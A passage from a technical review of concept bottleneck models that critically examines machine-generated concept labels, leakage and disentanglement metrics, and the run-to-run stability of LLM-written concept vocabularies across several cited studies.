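| Yan and colleagues' method | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 56.2% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | 47.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| MM-CBM | 58.8% | 71.1% |

The result for Yan and colleagues' method shows that a short vocabulary does not guarantee a low NEC. In their own tests, with a different CLIP network, a classifier using only 32 phrases identified 60.3% of the birds. But it could give weight to all 32 phrases for every species, and a reader would then have to combine 32 scores to follow one decision.

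The comparison slightly favors MM-CBM, which picks the five concepts that contribute most for each pair of image and class. The model can therefore use more than five concepts for one species across many photographs. In the original measure, a zero weight stays zero for every image.

NEC also counts concepts regardless of what their scores mean. It guards against random concept layers, but not against leakage into a few scores. If training changed the row for "irregular border" from (1, 1) to (2, −1), that one score would reproduce the black-box classifier, with an NEC of one. The classifier would look very easy to interpret, even though "irregular border" no longer described what the score measured.

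### When the choice of concepts matters

Random words do much worse than GPT-3's phrases when the list is short. With a list of four, Yan and colleagues' classifier identified 13.0% of the CUB birds using GPT-3's phrases and 2.4% using random words. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 60% and 31%.

This comparison favours GPT-3, because the researchers searched its whole list for a good set of phrases but seem to have used the random phrases without a search. With eight GPT-3 phrases, choosing them by search instead of at random raised accuracy on CUB from 7.0% to 31.7%.

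A fairer test keeps the search the same and changes what GPT-3 is asked. When Yan and colleagues asked for useful features for distinguishing each bird, the best eight phrases gave 31.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 19.6% when they asked for useless features and to 5.9% when they asked for random visual features. So the content of the candidates does affect accuracy when the classifier can use only a few of them.

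The MM-CBM paper reports a related experiment on its list of 370 bird concepts. The experiment ranked the concepts by how strongly the species names activated them, kept the top 50, 100, 200 or 300, and retrained the model each time. It also retrained the model on random selections of the same size. Because these selections contained real concepts from the same list, the experiment tests the value of choosing well among sensible concepts and doesn't compare sensible concepts with nonsense.

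| Concepts kept | Accuracy, ranked | Accuracy, random | Images with a concept, ranked | Images with a concept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.6% | 10.9% | 44.8% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 24.3% | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 200 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 300 | 70.7% | 72.4% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

The ranked list gave much higher accuracy than the random list at 50 concepts, but lower accuracy by 200. On ImageNet, where the full list has 4,751 concepts, the ranked list's lead was smaller and disappeared between 2,000 and 3,000 concepts.

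A possible reason is coverage, the share of photographs in which at least one of the remaining concepts was marked as present (last two columns). At 50 concepts, the random list covered less than a quarter of the photographs, so the model had little to learn from. The ranked list covered twice as many. At 200, the random list covered slightly more photographs than the ranked list and was also more accurate. Some of the ranked list's advantage with fewer concepts may therefore come from choosing concepts that apply to many birds. Such concepts are useful, but they are not necessarily the field marks an ornithologist would choose.

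Another test in the same paper depends more directly on what the scores mean. The researchers raised the scores of the concepts marked as present in each CUB photograph, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled the concept labels among the scores and raised the same number of scores per image, accuracy fell to 53.5%. A random concept layer could not pass this test, because its scores have no connection to the labels.

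But the concept labels may also have revealed the species. They came from OWLv2, an object detector, which the researchers prompted only with the concepts the language model had listed for the bird's own species. If they labelled the test photographs this way too, raising the "present" scores gave the classifier part of the answer.

### Testing the concept scores without a flexible label predictor

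Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish the quality of the concept scores from the accuracy of the whole classifier. They study post-hoc CBMs, which keep a trained image network fixed and add a concept layer and a label predictor on top. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM are both of this type.

They first filled the concept layer with random numbers and trained only the label predictor. On CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset called Elements, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts were only slightly better than random layers of the same size. A second linear model, trained to reconstruct the original features from the random scores, also became more accurate as the number of concepts grew, as expected from the algebra.

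They then used Elements to check the concept scores themselves. Each image shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, and there are 36 classes. Because the researchers knew the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts, they could use it in place of the trained label predictor. A trained predictor can learn to compensate for distorted concept scores, but the fixed rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

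| Training of the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, a newer image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
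| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All six models scored nearly perfectly on the usual accuracy measure, but with the correct rule, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did little better than guessing, which would give about 3%. Its concept accuracy of 85% is also misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one image. A detector that marks most concepts as absent can therefore be right most of the time while missing the properties that identify the object. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting concepts that were present.

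They trace the failures to two causes. The first is a difference between the images used to teach a concept and the images in the task. A concept layer that learned "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise a striped square. To estimate this risk, they train another classifier to distinguish the two sets of images using their features, and calculate 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. This measure is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. The correlation between this measure and the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB. A developer can calculate the measure without concept labels for the new task.

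The other cause is a consistent pattern in the labelling errors. If a vision-language model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept layer will learn to score water, and more photographs of the same kind will not correct it. Random errors have no such pattern and tend to cancel out, which is why flipping a quarter of the labels at random did so little damage. For a linear concept layer, the researchers show that training on faulty labels still gives the right result if the errors average to zero when multiplied by each of the network's features.

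One proposal is to rank the models that supply the labels by the correlation between their labelling errors and the features, with lower correlations preferred. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which puts Grounding DINO first. Yet Grounding DINO produced by far the worst result under the correct rule. The three correlations differ only slightly, and a correlation does not measure how large the errors are, so this ranking is a poor basis on its own for choosing a labelling model.

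Elements is also an unusually hard test for models trained on natural photographs, since it shows geometric shapes on a white background. The size of the failures may therefore be different for birds or skin lesions. The same pattern in the errors also appeared on CUB, where all three models' mistakes on the first 50 attributes were correlated with the network's features. But calculating those errors requires trusted concept labels, which developers who rely on machine labelling usually don't have.

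## Machine labels checked against expert labels

The Elements experiment could expose bad concept scores because its designers made the images and knew the true value of every concept. Debole and colleagues ran a comparable check on three larger datasets in which every image already has concept labels. They gave each model the dataset's own concept list instead of one written by GPT-3, so phrases about birdsong or the hardness of minerals could not cause errors. Any remaining errors had to come from the model that labelled the training images or from the network that learned from those labels.

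### Three datasets, three machine labellers

Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of one object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to tell whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict gender from 39 concepts such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". The third dataset, CUB, has 112 bird attributes.

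Debole and colleagues call the human labels expert annotations, although crowdworkers made the CUB ones. The CelebA list includes "attractive" and "big nose", which careful people could disagree about, so some of the machines' errors there may be differences of opinion.

The researchers tested CLIP, which supplies the concept scores in LaBo and Label-free CBM, and Grounding DINO, the object detector in VLG-CBM. They also asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, a yes/no question about every concept in every training image. In the table, precision is the share of machine "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the human labels, and recall is the share of human "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the machine labels.

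| Labeller | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures overstate how well it would perform without human labels. CLIP returns a similarity score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers used some of the human labels to fit a cut-off for each concept. A developer who uses CLIP because there are no human labels could not do this.

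The results for Shapes3d are poor even though its concepts are the simplest. Grounding DINO found nearly two thirds of the true concepts, but more than four in five of its detections were wrong. LLaVA-Phi3 did about as well as guessing. A random "yes" would be right 12% of the time, because only five of the 42 concepts are true of each image. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes look too unlike the photographs the models learned from, rather than that the models have trouble with colours and shapes in general. Hospital scans may pose the same problem.

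The CUB figures may overstate how well LLaVA-Phi3 labels concepts from images, because the prompt that Debole and colleagues gave it begins by naming the image's class, which in CUB is the bird's species. If the reference labels are the species-wide ones that Koh and colleagues made, a model could match many of them from general knowledge of the species, without using the image.

All three labellers are small by current standards. The researchers left larger ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, for later work and noted that developers seldom use them for labelling because they require so much computation.

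### Good labels from poor concept scores

Debole and colleagues then trained one CBM with each kind of machine label and one with the human labels, and tested them all on new images. They evaluated the final labels with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. They evaluated the concept scores with AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it.

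On CelebA, the concept AUC of the machine-labelled models was between 0.32 and 0.51. The researchers describe the measure as the ordinary AUC and mention no rescaling. If that is right, a model with an AUC of 0.32 ranks a face with lipstick below a face without it about two times in three, and reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.68.

That reading is probably wrong. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) remeasured the same types of model on the same datasets and found nearly the same label F1, but a concept AUC of 0.62 to 0.68 on CelebA. They do not explain the change. The earlier figures would make sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of positive cases (0.22 on CelebA) instead of the usual 0.5. The table gives both sets of figures, which rank the models in the same order.

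| Model on CelebA | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC, first study | Concept AUC, second study | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA baseline | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
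| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Label-free CBM has the highest label F1, beating even the model trained on human labels, but its concept scores are much worse. Its explanation for classifying a face as male, for example, would often be false. Debole and colleagues describe a model that wrongly detects a necktie and then uses that detection to reach the right label. As with random concepts, the label predictor can get the information it needs from concept scores that don't match the concepts' names.

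The CUB results show where some of that information comes from. Label-free CBM reached a label F1 of 0.68, almost level with the human-labelled model's 0.69, although its concept AUC in the second study was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Its image network had learned to recognise the 200 species before the concept layer was added. LaBo, which had no such network, reached a label F1 of only 0.27. It also had only 112 phrases here, whereas it normally uses thousands for these birds.

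Better machine labels produced better concept scores. VLG-CBM, trained on Grounding DINO's accurate CUB labels, had a concept AUC of 0.91 in the second study, close to the human-labelled model's 0.97. Its label F1 of 0.60 was lower than Label-free CBM's, so a developer comparing only label F1 would have chosen Label-free CBM, even though VLG-CBM's concept scores were more accurate.

### How the leakage score works

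Earlier tests for leakage required someone to name concepts that should be irrelevant to the label, then checked whether the label could still be predicted from them. Debole and colleagues wanted a score that needs no such judgement. They compute it in four steps.

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Take the weakest concept and train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the concept's true values and the other from the model's scores for it. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's to get the gap.
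3. Repeat with the two weakest concepts, then the three weakest, and so on up to the full list.
4. Add up the positive gaps and divide by the largest total they could have reached:

LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / Σ (1 − F1 from true values).

Suppose the skin-lesion model's true concept values give an F1 of 0.5 with one concept, 0.6 with two and 0.8 with all three, while the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75. The scores' F1 differs from the true values' by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05, and the positive differences add up to 0.4. The true values fall short of a perfect F1 by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which adds up to 1.1. LEAK is 0.4 divided by 1.1, or 0.36, so the gains from using the model's scores amount to about a third of that shortfall.

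The researchers tested LEAK on 16 simulated concepts, four of which determined the label. LEAK was 0.02 for random scores and 0.001 for true values with added noise. When they mixed the label into every score, LEAK rose to between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise masked the label. Blending the true concepts into one another gave about 0.59, because the irrelevant concepts then carried information from the relevant ones.

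On CelebA, the LLaVA baseline's leakage of 0.99 means that even its scores for concepts unrelated to gender predict gender almost perfectly. A likely cause is the prompt, which named the image's class. In this dataset the class is the person's gender, so LLaVA-Phi3 already had the answer to the task in its input when it answered questions about hats and earrings. The concept encoder then learned from those answers.

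Human labels did not prevent leakage either. The standard CBM had a leakage score of 0.41 on CelebA, with the largest contributions from "big lips" and "bald". As with "fur" for cats and dogs, the model may give every man a slightly higher score for baldness.

A low leakage score is harder to interpret, because a model that predicts the label badly has little to leak. VLG-CBM had a leakage of 0.06 and a label F1 of 0.52 on Shapes3d, and LaBo had a leakage of 0.01 and a label F1 of 0.27 on CUB. Across the CUB models, leakage and label F1 had a rank correlation of 0.97. The comparison is fairest on CelebA, where all the models predict the label about equally well.

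### Scores that mix several concepts

A score can also carry information about other concepts, whether or not that helps with the label. To measure this, Debole and colleagues train a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict the true concepts from the model's scores, and record how much each score contributes to predicting each concept. If P_j is the share of a score's contribution that goes to concept j, and there are k concepts, its disentanglement is

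D = 1 + Σ P_j log_k P_j.

A score that helps predict only one concept gets 1, and one that helps predict all of them equally gets 0. In the skin model, a score for "symmetrical" that was equally useful for predicting symmetry and irregular borders would get 0.37.

On Shapes3d, the score for "green object" in LaBo and Label-free CBM also responded to green and lime floors and walls, so a person correcting it would be changing a number that partly depended on the color of the room. Across 75 trained models, disentanglement rose with concept AUC (rank correlation 0.86), so less accurate concept scores usually also mixed in information about other concepts.

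The formula doesn't measure whether a score predicts the concept it is named after. If the score for "symmetrical" followed only "several colours", its disentanglement would still be a perfect 1. A developer therefore has to read disentanglement together with concept accuracy.

### What a detector is never asked

How developers query an object detector affects which errors a check can find, even though Grounding DINO's success on birds makes detectors look like the best available labellers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the detector OWLv2 to search each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, and counts every other concept in the vocabulary as absent.

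If "red breast" is on the robin's list but missing from the list of another red-breasted bird, every photograph of the second bird is labeled "absent" for a red breast without the detector being run for that concept. People who checked only the detector's positive labels would miss this error.

Auditors who check only concepts from a photograph's own class would also overestimate precision. A robin in a photograph usually has a red breast, so a "yes" for that concept is likely to be right even if the detector has found the wrong patch of red. A fair audit has to include concepts from other classes and photographs in which the detector found nothing. The same bias may explain Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on CUB, if the researchers asked it only about attributes of the right species.

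The system also labels how strongly each concept belongs to each class name by comparing the two phrases with a text model, all-mpnet-base-v2, without using photographs. Two phrases can be close in meaning without one being true of the other. For example, "white horn" probably scores well for the horned lark, which has tufts of feathers rather than horns.

### Concepts taken from hospital notes

Machine labelling is also attractive in medicine, where much of what doctors know about a patient is in free text. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used a small Llama-3 model to read the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. The task was to identify, after the fact, which patients had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals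 often fail to record. An expert clinician reviewed the records and diagnosed ARDS in 1,030 of the patients.

A standard CBM for this task used laboratory values, organ-failure scores and existing lung disease. Narain and colleagues added concepts from the notes, including pneumonia, cardiac arrest, cardiac failure and bilateral infiltrates (cloudy areas in both lungs on an X-ray). They fed these concepts directly to the label predictor as 0s and 1s.

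The model was prompted to act as a clinician, review the text as quickly as possible, and answer "No" if there was not enough information. Long records were split into pieces of 4,096 tokens, and the concept was set to 1 if the model answered "Yes" for any piece.

This rule favours recall over precision. If a patient has pneumonia, the record probably mentions it in several places, which gives the model several chances to find it. But each extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly answers "Yes" for 3% of pieces, a record of five pieces has a 14% chance of a false label. A sentence about a pneumonia that doctors suspected and then ruled out could cause a false "Yes".

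A clinician reading these concepts should therefore trust a "no" more than a "yes", and check the notes before relying on a "yes". A false "yes" affects the diagnosis differently depending on the concept. Pneumonia is a common cause of ARDS, so a false "yes" for pneumonia makes ARDS look more likely. Cardiac failure is an alternative explanation for the same breathing trouble, so a false "yes" for cardiac failure can hide a real case of ARDS.

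Narain and colleagues describe one patient of each kind. The standard CBM had correctly ruled out ARDS in the first, but the language model found pneumonia and ARDS in the notes and the prediction became positive. The second patient did have ARDS, but the language model reported a cardiac arrest that had not happened and the prediction became negative. Correcting one concept fixed the prediction in each case, which is easy for someone who has read the notes and knows which concept is wrong.

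On 50 patients from a separate group, adding the text concepts raised recall from 0.57 to 0.95 and precision from 0.63 to 0.69. This means the classifier found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases instead of 12, with nine false alarms instead of seven.

Part of this gain may come from a concept that is close to a prediction of the label. Narain and colleagues also asked the language model for its overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, and put the answer in the bottleneck. They argue that concepts from notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling. But the expert who assigned the labels had read the same kinds of notes, so the language model was partly repeating the expert's task. Their main evidence for reduced leakage is that the predictions share more information with the true labels, which would also happen if a concept revealed the label.

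In their correction experiments, replacing concepts in the standard CBM with their true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases, and replacing them with the average over all patients fixed 26. The experiment included only patients whom the model had misclassified, so replacing concepts could fix errors but could not create new ones. The results therefore do not show that correct values help more than arbitrary ones.

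### A guarantee without human labels

One response to unreliable labels is to keep only those that meet a statistical standard. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) start from Grounding DINO's boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They keep a concept if its confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts, and they choose λ using conformal risk control.

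The method needs a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures flaws in the set of concepts kept for an image. Li and Huai use three losses, for discriminability, coverage and diversity. Discriminability loss is high if the kept concepts match the image weakly compared with other classes' concepts. Coverage loss is high if some concepts on the class's list are not closely similar to any kept concept. Diversity loss is high if the kept concepts are few or very similar to each other.

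The user sets a limit α for each loss. The program then takes N images it has set aside for calibration and finds the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

α − (1 − α) / N.

With α = 0.2 and N = 500, the average has to be 0.1984 or less. The small reduction allows for the chance that the calibration images were unusually easy. The program repeats this for the other losses and uses the largest of the three values of λ. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α, whatever the distribution of the data, if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

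This guarantee ensures that the kept set does not leave out too much, but it doesn't limit the number of wrong labels. Li and Huai compute all three losses from the similarity of phrases and images, with no human labels. None of the losses can rise when the program keeps another concept, even a false one. Keeping "white horn" for a horned lark would lower the coverage loss. A strict limit on the losses can also force the program to accept detections with lower confidence.

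The discriminability limit may also be unusable when there are many classes. The loss is 1 minus the ratio of the kept phrases' summed similarity to the summed similarity of every other class's phrases. If 200 species had lists of equal length and roughly equal similarities, the loss would be about 0.995 even with every phrase kept.

Li and Huai tested the system on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. For concepts with few reliable detections, the system also creates extra training images by pasting a patch that shows the concept into another photograph of the same class. If the original detection was wrong, the new image repeats the mistake.

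### A small budget of human labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues accept that someone has to label some images and try to make those labels go further. Their system, VH-CBM, turns each image into a vector with CLIP or with DINOv3, an image model that learned without text. For each concept, a Gaussian process then estimates the value for a new image from the labelled images, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. The similarity between images with vectors a and b is

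K(a, b) = s² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²),

where s sets the scale and ρ sets how quickly a labelled image loses influence with distance. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. The process also reports how uncertain it is, which is useful in regions with few labelled images.

In VH-CBM, the labels alone determine what a concept's score means. The method never compares the concept's name with the image, so an error in how CLIP encodes the name cannot affect the score.

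The researchers began with 40 fully labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, the system selected which concept values to have labelled. On CelebA, it drew 95 images with 3,705 unlabelled values between them and requested the 2,340 with the least certain predictions. The labels came from the datasets, so the simulation did not include annotator fatigue or changes of mind.

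The table shows concept F1, averaged over the concepts. Derma is a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images.

| Dataset (share of training images) | Best machine-labelled CBM | Standard CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Standard CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (0.7%) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (1.4%) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
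| Derma (4.8%) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB (7.0%) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The machine-labelled models had no human labels, which put them at a clear disadvantage against VH-CBM. The standard CBM with 340 images is a better comparison, and VH-CBM beat it on all four datasets. A simple linear classifier on the same image vectors came closer to VH-CBM. With DINOv3, it did about as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from good image vectors and a few hundred human labels.

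Choosing the most uncertain values made little difference to the final results. When the researchers picked images at random instead, the CLIP version's concept F1 was 0.68 on CelebA and 0.81 on CUB, within 0.01 of the results in the table.

VH-CBM's scores were also better calibrated, meaning that concepts with a score of 70% were present about 70% of the time. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset, while LaBo's was between 0.77 and 0.89. A clinician could use such scores to decide which concepts to check by hand.

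The Derma result is less useful to a dermatologist than it looks, because its seven "concepts" are the seven types of lesion. The label is whether the lesion is malignant, so the model has to diagnose the lesion before it reaches the bottleneck. Nobody labelled borders, colours or streaks. The machine labellers still did badly, with a concept AUC between 0.50 and 0.57.

The number of answers needed to label 340 images grows with the vocabulary, from 13,260 for the 39 CelebA concepts to 38,080 for the 112 bird attributes. Because each concept has its own Gaussian process, changing the list doesn't make the answers for the remaining concepts useless, but each new concept needs its own labels.

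## Generating the same vocabulary five times

The more often a concept list changes, the more labelling and reviewing it requires. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* measured how much a list changes between runs of the same procedure.

### Five runs on CIFAR-100

The researchers ran their whole concept-writing procedure five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 classes of objects and animals. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the Label-free prompts and text filters. Each run made 600 calls, six per class, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely next word.

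To compare two lists, they turned every concept into a vector with the text model all-mpnet-base-v2 and matched concepts whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.75, allowing each concept only one match. The semantic Jaccard similarity averaged 0.48 over the ten possible pairs of lists.

Suppose two lists have 100 concepts each, and 65 concepts in one can be paired with concepts in the other. Together the lists contain 100 + 100 − 65 = 135 distinct concepts, and the shared fraction is 65 / 135 = 0.48. At this level of overlap, about a third of each list has no counterpart in the other.

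The average doesn't show how many concepts all five lists share. There may be a fixed core, with the same 65 concepts in every list and 35 that appear in that list alone. Or GPT-3.5 might draw on a pool of 154 plausible concepts, each with a 65% chance of being included on any run. Two lists would still share about 65 concepts, but only about 18 would appear in all five. An expert who approved the concepts in one list could then be much less sure which of them would keep reappearing than if there were a fixed core.

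The remedy would differ too. A developer might merge the results of two runs into one longer list. With the pool, two such lists would have a similarity of 0.78, because each would contain most of the pool. With the fixed core, the similarity would fall to 0.32, because merging would mainly add concepts that appear in only one run.

The researchers disclose as a limitation that they did not record a random seed for the vocabularies in their main experiments. Nobody can regenerate those lists exactly, so an auditor has to work from saved copies. It may also be unclear which model wrote the CUB list. It has 370 concepts, the same number Debole and colleagues counted in the published Label-free list. That could be a coincidence, but if the two lists are the same, GPT-3 wrote the concepts and the five runs tested a different model.

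### How the matching rule changes the figure

The similarity of 0.48 depends on the cut-off of 0.75. In the example with lists of 100, a stricter cut-off that removed ten of the 65 pairs would lower the similarity to 55 / 145 = 0.38. A looser one that added ten pairs would raise it to 75 / 125 = 0.60.

The 0.75 cut-off for matching concepts across lists is lenient compared with the procedure's own rule for removing near-duplicates within a list, which requires a similarity above 0.9. Two phrases with a similarity of 0.8 can therefore count as separate concepts in the same list but as one concept in different lists. The two cut-offs are only roughly comparable, because the step that removes near-duplicates uses a different mix of text models.

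Text models also tend to give high similarities to phrases that share most of their words, so "a long tail" might match "a short tail". The opposite error happens when one list has "black and white wings" and the other has "black wings" and "white wings", because only one of the shorter phrases can be paired even though the lists describe the same features. The researchers attribute some of the variation to such differences in wording and in how finely the lists divide concepts.

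They matched concepts greedily, which means that the program accepts a pair and never reconsiders it. Take these invented similarities between two lists of two concepts:

| | "ragged border" | "uneven outline" |
|---|---|---|
| "irregular border" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "blurred edge" | 0.78 | 0.60 |

If the program starts with the closest pair, it matches "irregular border" with "ragged border". The leftover pair scores 0.60, below the cut-off, so there is one match among three distinct concepts and the similarity is 0.33. Pairing the concepts the other way gives two matches and a similarity of 1. Greedy matching can therefore miss matches and understate the similarity. But the extra match here equates a blurred edge with a ragged border, which a dermatologist might well reject.

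The intent discovery study mentioned earlier, *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation*, finds the best overall pairing and uses no cut-off. It reports an average similarity of 0.91 across five seeds, which can't be compared directly with 0.48 because the two methods score the same lists differently. If the 65 good pairs in the lists of 100 had an average similarity of 0.87 and the 35 leftover pairs had 0.60, this method would give those lists a score of 0.78 instead of 0.48.

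### Different lists, nearly the same accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate the concepts for their ImageNet model a second time, then retrained the model. The new list had 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 in the old one, and accuracy was 71.89% instead of 71.95%. They also compared the two models' explanations for two photographs. Some concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries", contributed to both models' explanations in different amounts, and others appeared in only one model's explanation.

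*Concepts in Motion*, which introduces the video classifier MoTIF, reports five runs of GPT-5 with the same prompt. The prompt asked for more than 100 unique concepts for Breakfast, a dataset of videos of people preparing ten kinds of breakfast food and drink. The lists had 223, 140, 128, 175 and 161 concepts. Even if the longest list contained every concept in the shortest, their Jaccard similarity would be only 128 / 223 = 0.57.

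The longest and shortest lists share no identical entries. The longest consists of single words, such as "egg", "whisk" and "smile", and the shortest of phrases, such as "crack egg". Only the list of 140 includes "morning light" and "family sitting". Test accuracy still changed only moderately from list to list, on this dataset and others, which the researchers take as evidence that MoTIF is robust. They say they requested a distinct set each time, so some of the variety may be deliberate.

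An auditor, however, has to decide whether each concept is an acceptable reason for a prediction. "Morning light" describes when or where someone filmed a video, and most auditors would object to a classifier using it to tell coffee from pancakes. An auditor who had approved any of the other four lists would not have seen it, and could not have told from the accuracy figure that it had been added.

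As with the random words, a long list of concepts can support similar accuracy whatever they are, but individual predictions can still depend heavily on one concept. In the MoTIF paper, setting the most influential concept for each Breakfast video to zero changed about half of the predictions, while doing the same to a random concept changed only 3%.

Accuracy does fall when the list of concepts becomes very short. For the same dataset, the researchers had a vision-language model, Qwen 3 30B, write the concepts, and varied how aggressively they removed similar ones. With a CLIP ViT-B/32 network, accuracy was 52.7% with 193 concepts, 49.1% with 52 and 29.9% with 11. A sharp drop in accuracy can therefore show that a list has lost most of its concepts, but not that a bad concept has replaced a good one.

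Keeping the list fixed does not fully solve the problem, because two equally accurate classifiers can use the same concepts differently. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that perform almost as well as the best one. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train several CBMs at once on one vocabulary. Their training objective keeps every model's error low but rewards the models for giving the same image different concept scores. They report finding accurate but varied models on five datasets, including CUB and the HAM10000 skin lesion dataset, and suggest that experts choose the model whose reasoning they prefer.

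That would let an auditor choose, for example, a model that identifies a bird by its wings instead of its beak. But if two models scored every concept correctly, their scores would be identical, so some of the variety gained by rewarding different scores must come from wrong scores or differences in confidence. An auditor would therefore need to check the accuracy of the concept scores before choosing a model for its reasoning.

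### Reruns and prompt wordings

The five CIFAR-100 runs measured only how much the vocabulary varies by chance when everything else stays the same. A developer can remove most of that variation by setting the temperature to zero. The vocabulary may still change with the wording of the prompt, the language model or the sample of data.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows how different these kinds of stability can be. The study is about genes and has no concept bottleneck, but its task also requires a language model to produce a list of named items. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumours and lymph nodes. One prompt asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of zero. The table shows Jaccard similarities based on exact gene-name matches.

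| Model | Reruns of the top-20 prompt | Two wordings of the top-20 prompt | Agreement with the correct list in a filtering task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three models gave the same 20 genes on every rerun. When Riasat changed the prompt's wording, GPT-5.2 replaced three of the 20 and Gemini 3 replaced 17. Rerunning only the original prompt would not have shown how much Gemini's list depended on the wording.

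The two wordings differ slightly, however. Under one, the model should weigh the size of the difference in gene activity together with the statistical evidence for it. Under the other, it should rank mainly by size and use the evidence to break ties. Riasat acknowledges that this may shift the criterion, so a model that follows instructions should probably change some of its choices. Claude's list did not change, which could mean that it ignored the new instruction.

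The same kind of shift can go unnoticed in prompts for concept lists. A prompt for "the most important features for recognising a melanoma" invites non-visual concepts such as "has grown since last year", unlike a prompt for "the most visible features of a melanoma". A developer might still treat the two as equivalent. To test the effect of wording alone, a developer would have to compare prompts that an expert agrees mean the same.

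The last column of the table shows correctness on a task where the models had to list every gene whose adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical evidence, was above 0.05 and at most 0.10. There were 35 such genes, and finding them requires no judgement. Gemini 3 listed all 35 but, judging by the figures, also listed about 90 others. Claude found none of the 35. On another prompt, Claude repeatedly returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the data.

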